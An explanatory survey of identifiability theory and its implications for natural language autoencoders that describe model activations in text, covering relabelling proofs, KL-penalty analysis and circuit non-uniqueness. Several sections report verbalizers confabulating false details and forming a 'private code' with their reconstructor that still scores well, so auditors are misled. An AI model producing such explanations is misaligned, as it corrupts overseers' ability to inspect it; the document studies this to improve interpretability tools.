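Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors. Each model was a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses data into a few hidden numbers and reconstructs the data from them. A penalty keeps the hidden numbers close to a chosen distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The researchers compared six methods, each with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random seeds, which set the random choices in training.

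On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Runs with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than runs with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Without labels, researchers would need another way to recognise the good runs. The team checked several measures that don't require labels, including reconstruction error, and found some correlations with disentanglement but no clear pattern. They also tried choosing settings on one data set, where labels were available, and using them on another. When only the random seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. When the data set and disentanglement score were chosen at random, this fell to 54.9%, little better than chance.

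The data sets were simple, and the researchers fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so more tuning might have favoured some methods. The result is still a reason to be careful with any method that judges hidden variables by reconstruction, as an NLA does. A low reconstruction error showed that a model had kept the information, but did not reliably show whether the model had separated it into the true factors.

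### Adding an observed variable

One way to recover hidden variables is to observe something else that affects them. In the Gaussian test-score example, suppose the researcher also knows each student's school year. In one year both abilities have a variance of 1, and the rotated variables $a$ and $b$ are independent, as before. In another year verbal ability has a variance of 4 and numerical ability still has a variance of 1. The covariance of $a$ and $b$ is then $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$, so they are no longer independent. The true abilities are independent in both years, so the researcher can reject the rotated pair.

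*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to nonlinear mixtures. It shows that an ordinary VAE cannot identify its hidden variables, whatever single distribution one assumes for them. Its identifiable VAE (iVAE) uses an extra observed variable $u$, such as a class label or a time. The hidden variables must be independent once $u$ is known, their distributions must change with $u$, and the function that mixes them must stay the same.

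Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a simpler proof that shows most clearly why this works. For each group $u$, they write the log probability density of the data. It contains a complicated term for how the mixing function stretches space, but this term is the same in every group, so subtracting one group's equation from another's removes it. This leaves a set of linear equations connecting any two candidate solutions. With enough groups, one can solve these equations.

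In the iVAE theorem, "enough" means $nk + 1$ groups whose parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways, where $n$ is the number of hidden variables and $k$ is the number of parameters that describe how each one's distribution changes. Two abilities that change in both mean and variance would need five school years. In most cases, one can then recover the hidden variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. That transformation can lose information, and in the simplest models one recovers only the square of each variable. But if the variables are Gaussian and only their means change between groups, the rotation problem remains.

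On artificial data with five hidden variables and 40 groups, the recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three VAEs that did not use the groups failed to recover them. But the researchers had generated these data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. In a real application nobody can observe the hidden variables, so it is hard to check whether they are independent within each group.

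Khemakhem and colleagues originally stated that the theorem also covered discrete data, such as text. They later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, although their simulations still suggested that recovery might be possible.

Another option is to restrict the mixing function. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe proofs for functions made of linear pieces and for mixtures in which each hidden variable affects only some of the observed ones. However, too strong a restriction can make the problem linear again. For example, a function that preserves all small distances and angles exactly can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift.

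### What two language models with the same predictions share

Other researchers have studied whether two networks that make the same predictions must represent their inputs in the same way, regardless of whether either has found the true hidden variables. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the last-layer representations of two such language models must match up to a linear transformation.

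Write $f(x)$ for the last-layer activation in context $x$, and $g(y)$ for the stored vector of token $y$, which is one row of the matrix $W_U$ from the logit lens. The probability of each next token is then:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}.$$

Suppose that two training runs, marked ′ and *, end with exactly the same probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of tokens $y_A$ and $y_B$ is then also the same in both. Taking the ratio cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials, which leaves

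$$(g'(y_A) - g'(y_B))^\top f'(x) = (g^*(y_A) - g^*(y_B))^\top f^*(x).$$

If the activations have $M$ entries, choose $M$ pairs of tokens and put the differences between their vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L'$ and $L^*$. The $M$ equations become $L'^\top f'(x) = L^{*\top} f^*(x)$. When both matrices are invertible, it follows that

$$f'(x) = A f^*(x), \qquad A = (L^* L'^{-1})^\top,$$

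with the same matrix $A$ for every context. Roeder and colleagues call the invertibility requirement a diversity condition. It needs at least $M+1$ possible outputs with sufficiently varied vectors, which a language model's large vocabulary should easily supply.

The remaining ambiguity affects some kinds of interpretation more than others. If a linear probe detects French in one model's last layer, a suitably transformed probe will detect it equally well in the other's. But the seventh entry of one activation need not correspond to the seventh entry of the other, since $A$ can mix all the entries. Angles can also change, so the directions for two concepts may be perpendicular in one model but not in the other.

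The team ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured how well linear maps aligned each pair. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers. This result fits the theorem but does not strictly test it, because models of different sizes do not make identical predictions.

The main limitation for text explanations is that the theorem applies only to a layer whose activation feeds linearly into the prediction, and most of Anthropic's NLAs read an earlier layer.

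### Concepts behind the text

Agreement between models would be more informative if the shared representation also corresponded to concepts that people use. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that discrete hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$. It allows the concepts to depend on one another in any way. It also allows different concepts to produce the same text, which many earlier proofs rule out.

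Their theorem concerns $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of a combination of concepts $c$ given the context. It states that a model trained to predict the next token has the last-layer activation

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b,$$

where the bracket lists the log probability of every possible combination, $A$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. The activation is thus a linear function of how probable each combination is. This would help to explain why linear probes work so often, and why adding a fixed vector to an activation can change a concept such as truthfulness in the model's output.

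The theorem needs the same diversity condition as before, and the context and next token together must almost determine the concepts. For the approximation to hold, the tokens used in the proof must also imply nearly the same thing about the concepts. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable because each concept can produce many different tokens. But the proof needs these tokens to have varied stored vectors, and it isn't obvious how well a real vocabulary meets both requirements.

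Even if the formula holds exactly, it does not give a unique reading of an activation. 27 yes/no concepts have about 134 million combinations, while an activation has only thousands of entries, so many different sets of probabilities could give the same activation. We would need further assumptions to choose between them. The matrix $A$ is also unknown.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, using 27 yes/no concepts and pairs of examples that differ in only one concept. For each concept, they took the direction between the paired examples' activations and trained a linear classifier to tell the two examples apart. Each classifier lined up much more closely with its own concept's direction than with the other concepts' directions. Some of this agreement is expected because the directions and the classifiers were derived from the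 same examples. People also chose the concepts in advance, so the test supports the idea that these 27 concepts have linear directions but cannot show that they are the concepts the model uses.

### Consistent and correct

A method can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work on representations often failed to separate consistency from correctness, and they define each formally.

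A representation is statistically identifiable if all the best solutions to a training problem agree, up to some simple transformation $h$ and an error $\epsilon$:

$$\|f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'}\| \le \epsilon.$$

It is structurally identifiable if every best solution agrees with the true hidden variables $u$ in the same sense:

$$\|h \circ f_\theta - u\| \le \epsilon.$$

Structural identifiability is the stronger property, because solutions that are all close to the truth must also be close to one another.

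Agreement between a few training runs does not establish even the weaker property, statistical identifiability, because that property concerns all the best solutions and the runs may reach only some of them. For instance, several NLAs that begin with the same warm start may agree because none has moved far from it.

Nelson and colleagues also extend the theory to middle layers. If a network's outputs are identifiable, its middle layers are nearly identifiable up to rotation, reflection and shift. The size of the error depends on how much the later layers distort distances:

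$$\epsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta.$$

Here $L$ is 0 when the later layers preserve small distances exactly, and $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. The error grows quickly at first, with the square root rising from 0 at $L = 0$ to about 0.46 at $L = 0.1$ and about 1.73 at $L = 1$. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ is hard to measure in practice, although some common training techniques probably keep it small.

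They measured agreement directly in two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the best linear map, the average remaining difference was 13.1% of the diameter of the representation space. The best rotation left 15.0%, and only reordering the entries and changing their signs left 21.9%. Applying ICA to each model separately reduced the last figure to 20.2%, about a quarter of the best rotation's improvement. The copies share a good deal of structure but are not interchangeable.

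Theorems about ideal training do not rule out differences between real models' representations, because real training runs produce similar but never identical predictions. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that two language models can have similar next-token probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, without having similar last-layer representations.

Their theorem needs more assumptions to show that the recovered variables are correct as well as consistent. The true hidden variables must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the network must reconstruct the data perfectly. For example, a picture of a white square moving sideways satisfies the distance condition because each small step changes the same number of pixels. Under these assumptions, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA nearly recovers the true variables,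 up to order and sign.

The researchers tested this recipe on four image data sets with known factors. One score measured how far each recovered variable encoded a single true factor. Adding ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best specialised method they tested averaged 0.59. However, they used the true factors to choose each method's settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown, as they usually are for a language model's activations.

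The table sets out what each group of assumptions makes recoverable in theory.

| Assumptions | What becomes recoverable | What ambiguity remains |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture of independent Gaussian variables | The variances and covariances of the data, but no individual hidden variable | Any rotation of the hidden variables |
| Linear mixture of independent variables, at most one of them Gaussian | Each hidden variable | Order, sign and scale |
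| Any smooth, invertible mixture of independent variables, with unrelated samples | No individual hidden variable | Infinitely many ways of mixing the variables |
| The same mixture, plus an observed variable that changes the hidden distributions enough (Khemakhem and colleagues) | Each hidden variable | Order and a separate transformation of each variable; also rotation if the variables are Gaussian and only their means change |
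| Identical next-token probabilities and sufficiently varied token vectors (Roeder and colleagues) | The last-layer representation shared by different training runs | Any invertible linear map |
| Text generated by discrete concepts that it almost determines, plus conditions on the tokens (Liu and colleagues) | An approximate linear link between the last layer and the log probabilities of the concepts | The unknown linear map, which may not be invertible, and an approximation error |
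| Identifiable outputs and later layers that nearly preserve distances (Nelson and colleagues) | The middle-layer representation shared by different training runs | Rotation, reflection, shift and an error that grows with the distortion |
| Perfect reconstruction, independent non-Gaussian true variables, and a decoder and data-generating process that nearly preserve distances (Nelson and colleagues) | The true hidden variables, approximately, after ICA | Order, sign and an error |

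## Proofs about explanations written in text

In an NLA, the text takes the place of the hidden variable. Sentences can't be rotated as vectors can, but one sentence can replace another. Denamganaï uses this fact to prove that one cannot tell from a reconstruction score, however high, whether an explanation's words have their ordinary meanings. How much this matters for real NLAs depends on the rest of the training setup.

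### Exchanging one sentence for another

Suppose a model has only four possible activations, each a list of two numbers, and the verbalizer can write only four sentences. The table compares two NLAs. The original describes every prompt correctly, while the relabelled one swaps "trademarks" with "copyright" and "a recipe" with "a poem".

| What the user asks for | Activation | Original text | Relabelled text | Reconstruction in both NLAs |
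|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on trademarks | (2, 0) | "The user asks about trademarks" | "The user asks about copyright" | (1.8, 0) |
| Advice on copyright | (0, 2) | "The user asks about copyright" | "The user asks about trademarks" | (0, 1.8) |
| A recipe | (−2, 0) | "The user wants a recipe" | "The user wants a poem" | (−1.8, 0) |
| A poem | (0, −2) | "The user wants a poem" | "The user wants a recipe" | (0, −1.8) |

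The relabelled NLA needs its own reconstructor, which returns (1.8, 0) for the sentence about copyright, just as the original returns it for the sentence about trademarks. Every reconstruction is the same as before, with a squared error of 0.04. Always guessing the average activation, (0, 0), would give an error of 4, so both NLAs have an FVE of 0.99.

The four sentences can be assigned to the four activations in 24 ways, and each assignment gives an FVE of 0.99 with a matching reconstructor. Only one is right about all four prompts, and nine are wrong about all four. An assignment picked at random is right about one prompt on average.

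The general proof works in the same way. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling, a rule that replaces each text with another and never sends two texts to the same one. The new verbalizer writes $\sigma(z)$ wherever the old one wrote $z$. The new reconstructor undoes the replacement and then does what the old one did:

$$AR_{\text{new}}(\sigma(z)) = AR(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = AR(z).$$

Each activation therefore leads to the same reconstructions as before, with the same probabilities, so any score that depends only on the originals and their reconstructions, such as FVE or cosine similarity, stays the same. Under these scores, an NLA and its relabelled versions form one equivalence class.

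What a reader learns can change a great deal. Denamganaï measures this by giving a reader an explanation, one true account of the activation and several false ones, and recording how often the reader ranks the true account above a false one. Call this success rate $J_M$ for a reader $M$. The second proposition is

$$J_M(\sigma \circ AV) = J_{M \circ \sigma}(AV),$$

where $\sigma \circ AV$ is the relabelled verbalizer and $M \circ \sigma$ is a reader who sees $z$ but understands it as $\sigma(z)$. In the example, an English speaker who reads the relabelled texts does exactly as well as someone who reads the original texts but confuses trademarks with copyright and recipes with poems. Both end up with the same sentence in mind for each activation, so they rank the accounts identically.

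A reader who knew the relabelling could reverse it without losing any information. But an auditor can only read the explanations as ordinary English, and the score does not measure whether the NLA uses English in the ordinary way. The explanations can therefore be false throughout even with a perfect FVE of 1.

### What the transcript already contains

Denamganaï also proves a limit for transcript-level truths. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that the transcript $T$ settles, such as whether the prompt hints at C. Let $Z$ be the explanation of an activation $h$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand. Then

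$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T) = H(Y).$$

Suppose that half of all prompts contain the hint, so the uncertainty is one bit. Reading the transcript provides the whole bit. Suppose the activation has partly lost the hint, and the best possible guess from it is right 90% of the time whether or not the prompt contains the hint. The activation then carries about 0.53 bits about the hint. The verbalizer works from the activation, so its explanation can carry no more than that. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

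The explanation adds no information about $Y$ for someone who already has the transcript. It may still save time, since a short explanation can be easier to use than a very long transcript. Denamganaï notes that the inequality limits what a text contains, not what a reader with limited time or ability can get from it.

The ceiling does not apply to processing-level truths. Someone who knew the target model's weights could in principle compute every activation from the transcript, and would learn nothing new from seeing them. Anyone else can also use activations to learn something about the weights, such as a habit that the model acquired in fine-tuning. This is the main reason to read activations. However, a single activation provides limited information even about processing, because the next layer also uses information from earlier tokens. The model's answer may therefore depend on facts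 that the explained activation never contained.

One step of the proof assumes that the verbalizer's only source of information is the activation. For real NLAs, this is reasonable for facts about a particular prompt but less safe for facts about the target model. The verbalizer may get facts about the model from its own weights, as in the case of the fictional Oxford study, so an explanation can contain more information about it than the activation did.

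### False claims that the score ignores

A relabelling needs a matching change in the reconstructor, but a false claim can escape detection without one. Dingeto (2026) points out in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that the objective gives the same reward to claims that lead to the same reconstruction. This is because if $AR(z) = AR(z')$, both reconstructions are equally far from the original activation. For example, "the arrests of 1519" and "the arrests of 1619" score the same if the reconstructor's output doesn't depend on the year.

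The length limit gives some protection against false additions, but not against false details such as a wrong year. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a verbalizer that had learned to end every explanation with the same irrelevant sentence. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 12% of training, probably because explanations were limited to 150 tokens and other words were more useful for reconstruction. A wrong year uses no more tokens than the right one, so a length limit does not favor correcting it.

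False details can also be useful to the reconstructor. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 forum post, describes an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B in which about 90% of specific claims had no support in the input. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. The reconstructor was therefore relying heavily on details that were mostly false. This can happen if the false details vary with the activation in a regular way, as they do under a relabelling. Dingeto calls such wording a private code when only the jointly trained pair can interpret it.

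### How the KL penalty chooses between texts

A short calculation shows how strongly the KL penalty favours the wording of the warm start. For one activation and a fixed reconstructor, let $\pi(z)$ be the probability that the verbalizer writes text $z$, let $\pi_0(z)$ be the reference model's probability, and let $r(z)$ be the reward. Training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z)\, r(z) - \beta \sum_z \pi(z) \log \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}.$$

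The claim to prove is that the best $\pi$ is the ideal verbalizer given earlier, written here with its constant:

$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{\pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_z \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r(z) = \beta \log(\pi^*(z)/\pi_0(z)) + \beta \log C$. After substituting this for the reward, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel, which leaves

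$$J(\pi) = \beta \log C - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the verbalizer. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best verbalizer is therefore exactly $\pi^*$, and the odds between any two texts are

$$\frac{\pi^*(z_1)}{\pi^*(z_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(z_1)}{\pi_0(z_2)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(z_1) - r(z_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

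If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the texts keep their starting odds. If the reference model is 99 times more likely to write a false text than a true one, the true text needs a reward higher by $\beta \ln 99$, or about $4.6\beta$, to reach even odds.

The size of this gap depends on $\beta$. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the error and $\beta$ is 0.01, the value in Bazzani and Mossing's replication, the true text must reduce the error by about 4.5%. AlexWortega's small hobby reproduction, *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, used 0.05, which raises the requirement to about 20%. These figures are rough because GRPO often rescales rewards within each group of texts, the reconstructor changes during training, and training stops short of the ideal solution.

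A true claim can thus improve reconstruction and still be less likely to be produced than a false one. For instance, suppose the starting odds favor the false text by 99 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.01. If the true text reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.29, its odds improve about 30-fold, but the verbalizer would still be about 3 times as likely to produce the false text.

The KL penalty also weakens the relabelling argument, because it is not a reconstruction score. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer describes a trademark prompt as being about trademarks 99% of the time and about copyright 1% of the time. A verbalizer that reversed these proportions could achieve the same FVE with a matching reconstructor, but it would incur a KL penalty of about $4.5\beta$, so the original does better on the full training objective. A relabelling can leave both the score and the penalty unchanged only if it exchanges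 texts that are equally likely under the reference model.

The penalty favors the language of the warm start, whether or not that language is accurate. If the warm start had trained the verbalizer to confuse trademarks with copyright, the penalty would make that mistake harder to correct.

### Whether real networks could relabel their texts

Almost all the relabellings that the proof allows are impossible for a network to learn. They follow no pattern, so the network would have to memorise a replacement for each text separately, and with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are about $10^{776}$ possible texts of 150 tokens. But some of the simplest relabellings take only a single rule and could mislead an auditor, such as swapping "trademark" with "copyright" or "rewarded" with "penalized".

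A better reason to expect ordinary English is that the reconstructor starts as a copy of a language model that already associates "trademark" with trademarks. It would have to unlearn this association for a swap to occur, and training doesn't directly reward a swap because it doesn't improve reconstruction. But the pretrained weights are not enough to ensure ordinary English, since some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced garbled text.

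A penalty doesn't guarantee readable explanations either. In AlexWortega's runs with the standard reward, the verbalizer started using a fixed template, with openings such as "Immediate semantic expectations", while the FVE rose. The model was small and the experiments were informal, so this may not happen in larger NLAs.

The argument is also limited because it compares an NLA only with relabelled versions of itself. Denamganaï acknowledges that higher scores could still go with truer explanations among the NLAs that training produces. There is some evidence that they do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could anticipate what the activation should contain, and results improved on all five as the FVE rose. Some gains were modest, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA.

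The relationship looks much weaker across different NLAs. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the NLAs for the two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tasks. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* makes a similar comparison with its own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, which reached an FVE of 0.70, though a judge found only 7.6% of its claims plausible. The Opus NLA had an FVE of 0.61, and the text supported 64% of its thematic claims and 24% of its detailed claims. A reader therefore can't use FVE to decide which of two NLAs to believe. This does not show that a lower FVE causes better explanations, because the models and the judging methods differ.

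*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* offers a more direct test, because it keeps the target model the same. It adds a fact-checking term to the reward, which is the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also occur in the original passage. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Part of the improvement may come from leaving out false names instead of correcting them, and the check accepts only exact matches. Still, the verbalizers before and after this training had nearly the same reconstruction score, so the ordinary reward had provided almost no incentive to improve on this measure of accuracy.

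Denamganaï suggests why the relationship might be weak, in a conjecture that remains unproved. Two accounts that differ in one claim are almost the same string, so a reconstructor that responds smoothly to text should give them almost the same reconstruction. One version of the conjecture says that a reader who compares accounts with the activation by means of the reconstructor has a success rate of at most

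$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{C L w}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Here $w$ is the share of the text that changes, $L$ is the most the reconstruction can turn per unit of changed text, $s$ is the random variation in the comparison, and $C$ is a constant. If $w$ is small, the bound is close to one half, which is no better than guessing.

The weak point is that $L$ may be large. In an example from *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, replacing names such as "Bing Maps" and "Redmond, WA" with unrelated ones in an explanation of a passage about mapping software lowered that sample's FVE by 0.89. When a few words can have this much effect, the bound is consistent with both good and poor discrimination. Denamganaï also thinks the strongest version of the conjecture, that almost every optimal NLA would discriminate poorly, is probably false. It fails wherever the facts that improve reconstruction are also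 the ones that distinguish truth from falsehood.

### What carries over from hidden variables

The definition of identifiability applies to text unchanged, since it does not require the answers to be numbers. The basic impossibility argument also carries over. Locatello and colleagues transformed hidden variables in a way that a decoder could undo, and relabelling does the same to sentences. Including the KL penalty makes the match closer, because a relabelling must then preserve the reference probabilities to be entirely undetectable, just as their transformation had to preserve the assumed distribution of the hidden variables.

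The theorems that guarantee recovery apply to text only by analogy. Khemakhem and colleagues proved theirs for continuous hidden variables and withdrew the extension to discrete data. Roeder and colleagues related the last-layer activations of two models that make the same predictions, but their result does not determine which sentence describes either model's activations. The activations could match perfectly up to a linear map while the two models' verbalizers produce incompatible texts.

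Explanations written in text also have no equivalent of the true hidden variable. A student's verbal ability, if it exists, helps produce the test scores, but no English sentence produced the activation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes a reading of the theory that suits this case better, in which "true" hidden variables are reference points for stating which distinctions someone can recover from the available variation and assumptions. Identifiability then describes a class of internal structures that all fit the evidence, rather than one correct list of concepts. For explanations, the task is to find out which differences between texts the evidence can settle. For example, it may be easy to tell whether an activation is about law or cooking, but impossible to choose between two accounts of a motive.

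The positive theorems rely on side information, such as the school year in the test-score example. The warm start offers more than a school year in one respect, because it pairs each activation with a whole text. If those texts correctly described the activations, the warm start would be ordinary supervised training and would determine what the words mean.

But Claude writes the texts from the passage alone. If two target models read the same passage and process it differently, Claude will write the same text for both, apart from random variation. The warm start can therefore connect words to facts about the passage, but it supplies only Claude's general expectations about how language models process text, which are not evidence about a particular model.

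Later training also doesn't reliably repair a bad starting point, since an NLA that starts from mostly false texts can reconstruct activations almost as well as a normal one. The warm start seems to narrow the possible answers without showing that the remaining one is right, much as a listener who hears that two numbers add up to 10 can reach a single answer by assuming they are equal.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

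Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test even for an NLA that uses English normally, unlike a relabelled one. They distinguish sufficiency from faithfulness. An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to recover the activation, and faithful if it correctly describes the activation's role in producing the model's output.

Their example is an explanation that makes two claims. The first is that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state and may give the reconstructor everything it needs, so deleting the second might not change the score. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector. An experimenter could tell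 the versions apart by altering the state and checking whether the model delivers bad news differently.

An otherwise true explanation can also lack a claim about a role. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it may first work out "Texas" and then "Austin". The phrases "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps to explain how the model arrived at Texas. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would give both phrases the same score. Šekrst and Geld admit that this is an idealisation, since a real activation contains much more than one concept.

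Šekrst and Geld find support in the test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations. Deleting false claims related to the passage worsened reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score depends on how close a claim is to the activation, and that true claims score well because they are usually the closest. They also point out that all the deleted claims were about the input text. The test therefore provides no evidence about claims that describe the model's processing.

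The best reply is that words about a role can change the reconstruction in a way that affects the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always answered with an even one. They edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. If the activation encodes how the model represents the reward, and the reconstructor decodes the words correctly, a false explanation should move the reconstruction in the wrong direction and lower the score.

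Šekrst and Geld accept the result but not the conclusion. In their view, the edited word picks out a different region of activation space, and any other wording that led to the same region would also score well, accurate or not. The model's behaviour, not the wording, showed that the region was important. They add that the steering would have worked equally well if the activation had represented the instructions rather than a belief about them.

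The reply shows that claims about a role need not be idle, but how much protection this gives depends on how strongly the activation encodes the role. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a strong preference from the warm start could outweigh a role that accounts for one percentage point of the variance, as in the calculation with errors of 0.30 and 0.29.

The score cannot rule out some false claims about an activation's role, because that role depends partly on what later layers do with the activation. Suppose two models are identical up to layer $\ell$ and different afterwards. They produce the same activations at layer $\ell$, so with the same reconstructor, any given text gets the same score for both. Yet the same activation could lead one model, but not the other, to soften bad news.

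## Non-uniqueness measured in circuits and feature dictionaries

A text label often describes a part of a network that some other method has already picked out. For example, "References to specific tech products and their features" labels one SAE feature, and an SAE trained with a different random seed might not contain that feature. In that case, even a perfect label would depend on an arbitrary choice of what to label. Researchers have measured how much this choice can vary, most thoroughly in networks small enough to check every possibility.

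### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to state which simpler logic gates the network combines and which neurons compute them. There are several ways to build XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for either "A without B" or "B without A". Both always give the right output, so one has to look inside the network to find out which it uses.

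Researchers use two strategies to explain a network's behaviour. One, called "where-then-what", first finds a circuit, a part of the network that still produces the behaviour when everything else is removed, and then works out what each neuron in it computes. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for logic gates whose values matched each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

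The "what-then-where" strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for neurons that act like the algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, an experimenter intervenes on a group of neurons by giving them the values they would have on a different input, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether the network and the algorithm produce the same output. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 algorithms for XOR and tested two of them. Both passed perfectly, and the team found 159 ways to match them to neurons.

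Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, even after trivial variations such as swapping the names 0 and 1 are excluded. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where.

Many explanations can fit an XOR network because each only has to be right about four combinations of inputs. The counts fell when the team trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, so a language model's much richer task may rule out many more explanations. But the problem remained in the one larger network they tried, which was trained on more realistic data to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

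Preferring simple explanations did not single one out either. Méloux and colleagues question dismissing an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. For researchers who want a unique answer, they suggest either stricter causal tests that also justify leaving out the rest of the network, or requiring an explanation to pass several unrelated tests. They are not sure that uniqueness is always achievable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

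### Why more questions can help

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

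The paper separates several reasons an explanation can fail, which researchers often lump together. An explanation can be wrong because of limited data or an unlucky seed, because no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, or because the researchers measured one thing and made a claim about another, as when they treat a successful probe as proof that the network uses a concept. The paper focuses mainly on non-identifiability, which better statistics alone can't fix.

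Its simplest example is a network that copies its input $X$ to two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. A researcher who only checks whether a circuit reproduces the output therefore can't choose among $A$, $B$ and the two together. Asking for the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, which play identical roles.

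Interventions can distinguish these explanations. If we set the input to 0 but force $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, while an explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only $A$ in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons.

The paper generalises this by treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Its average error is

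$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e)\right],$$

where $\mu$ specifies how often each question $q$ comes up and $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers must also state which explanations $e$ they allow. The task is identifiable if a single allowed explanation has the lowest error, up to harmless differences. If some explanation answers everything perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. When several remain, the paper recommends reporting the whole set instead of an arbitrary member.

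An NLA's reconstruction score fits this scheme, with a single question about what numbers the activation contains. The earlier example of two models that share their first layers but treat bad news differently shows why this question is not enough. Asking what happens after an experimenter changes the activation could distinguish explanations that the reconstruction score cannot, but the experimenter has to know which changes would be informative. The paper treats finding such changes in a large network with many backup pathways as an open problem.

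### Comparing with a random network

The paper also proposes a direct test for dead salmon results. Researchers apply the same method to the real network and to $B$ copies with random weights, then calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

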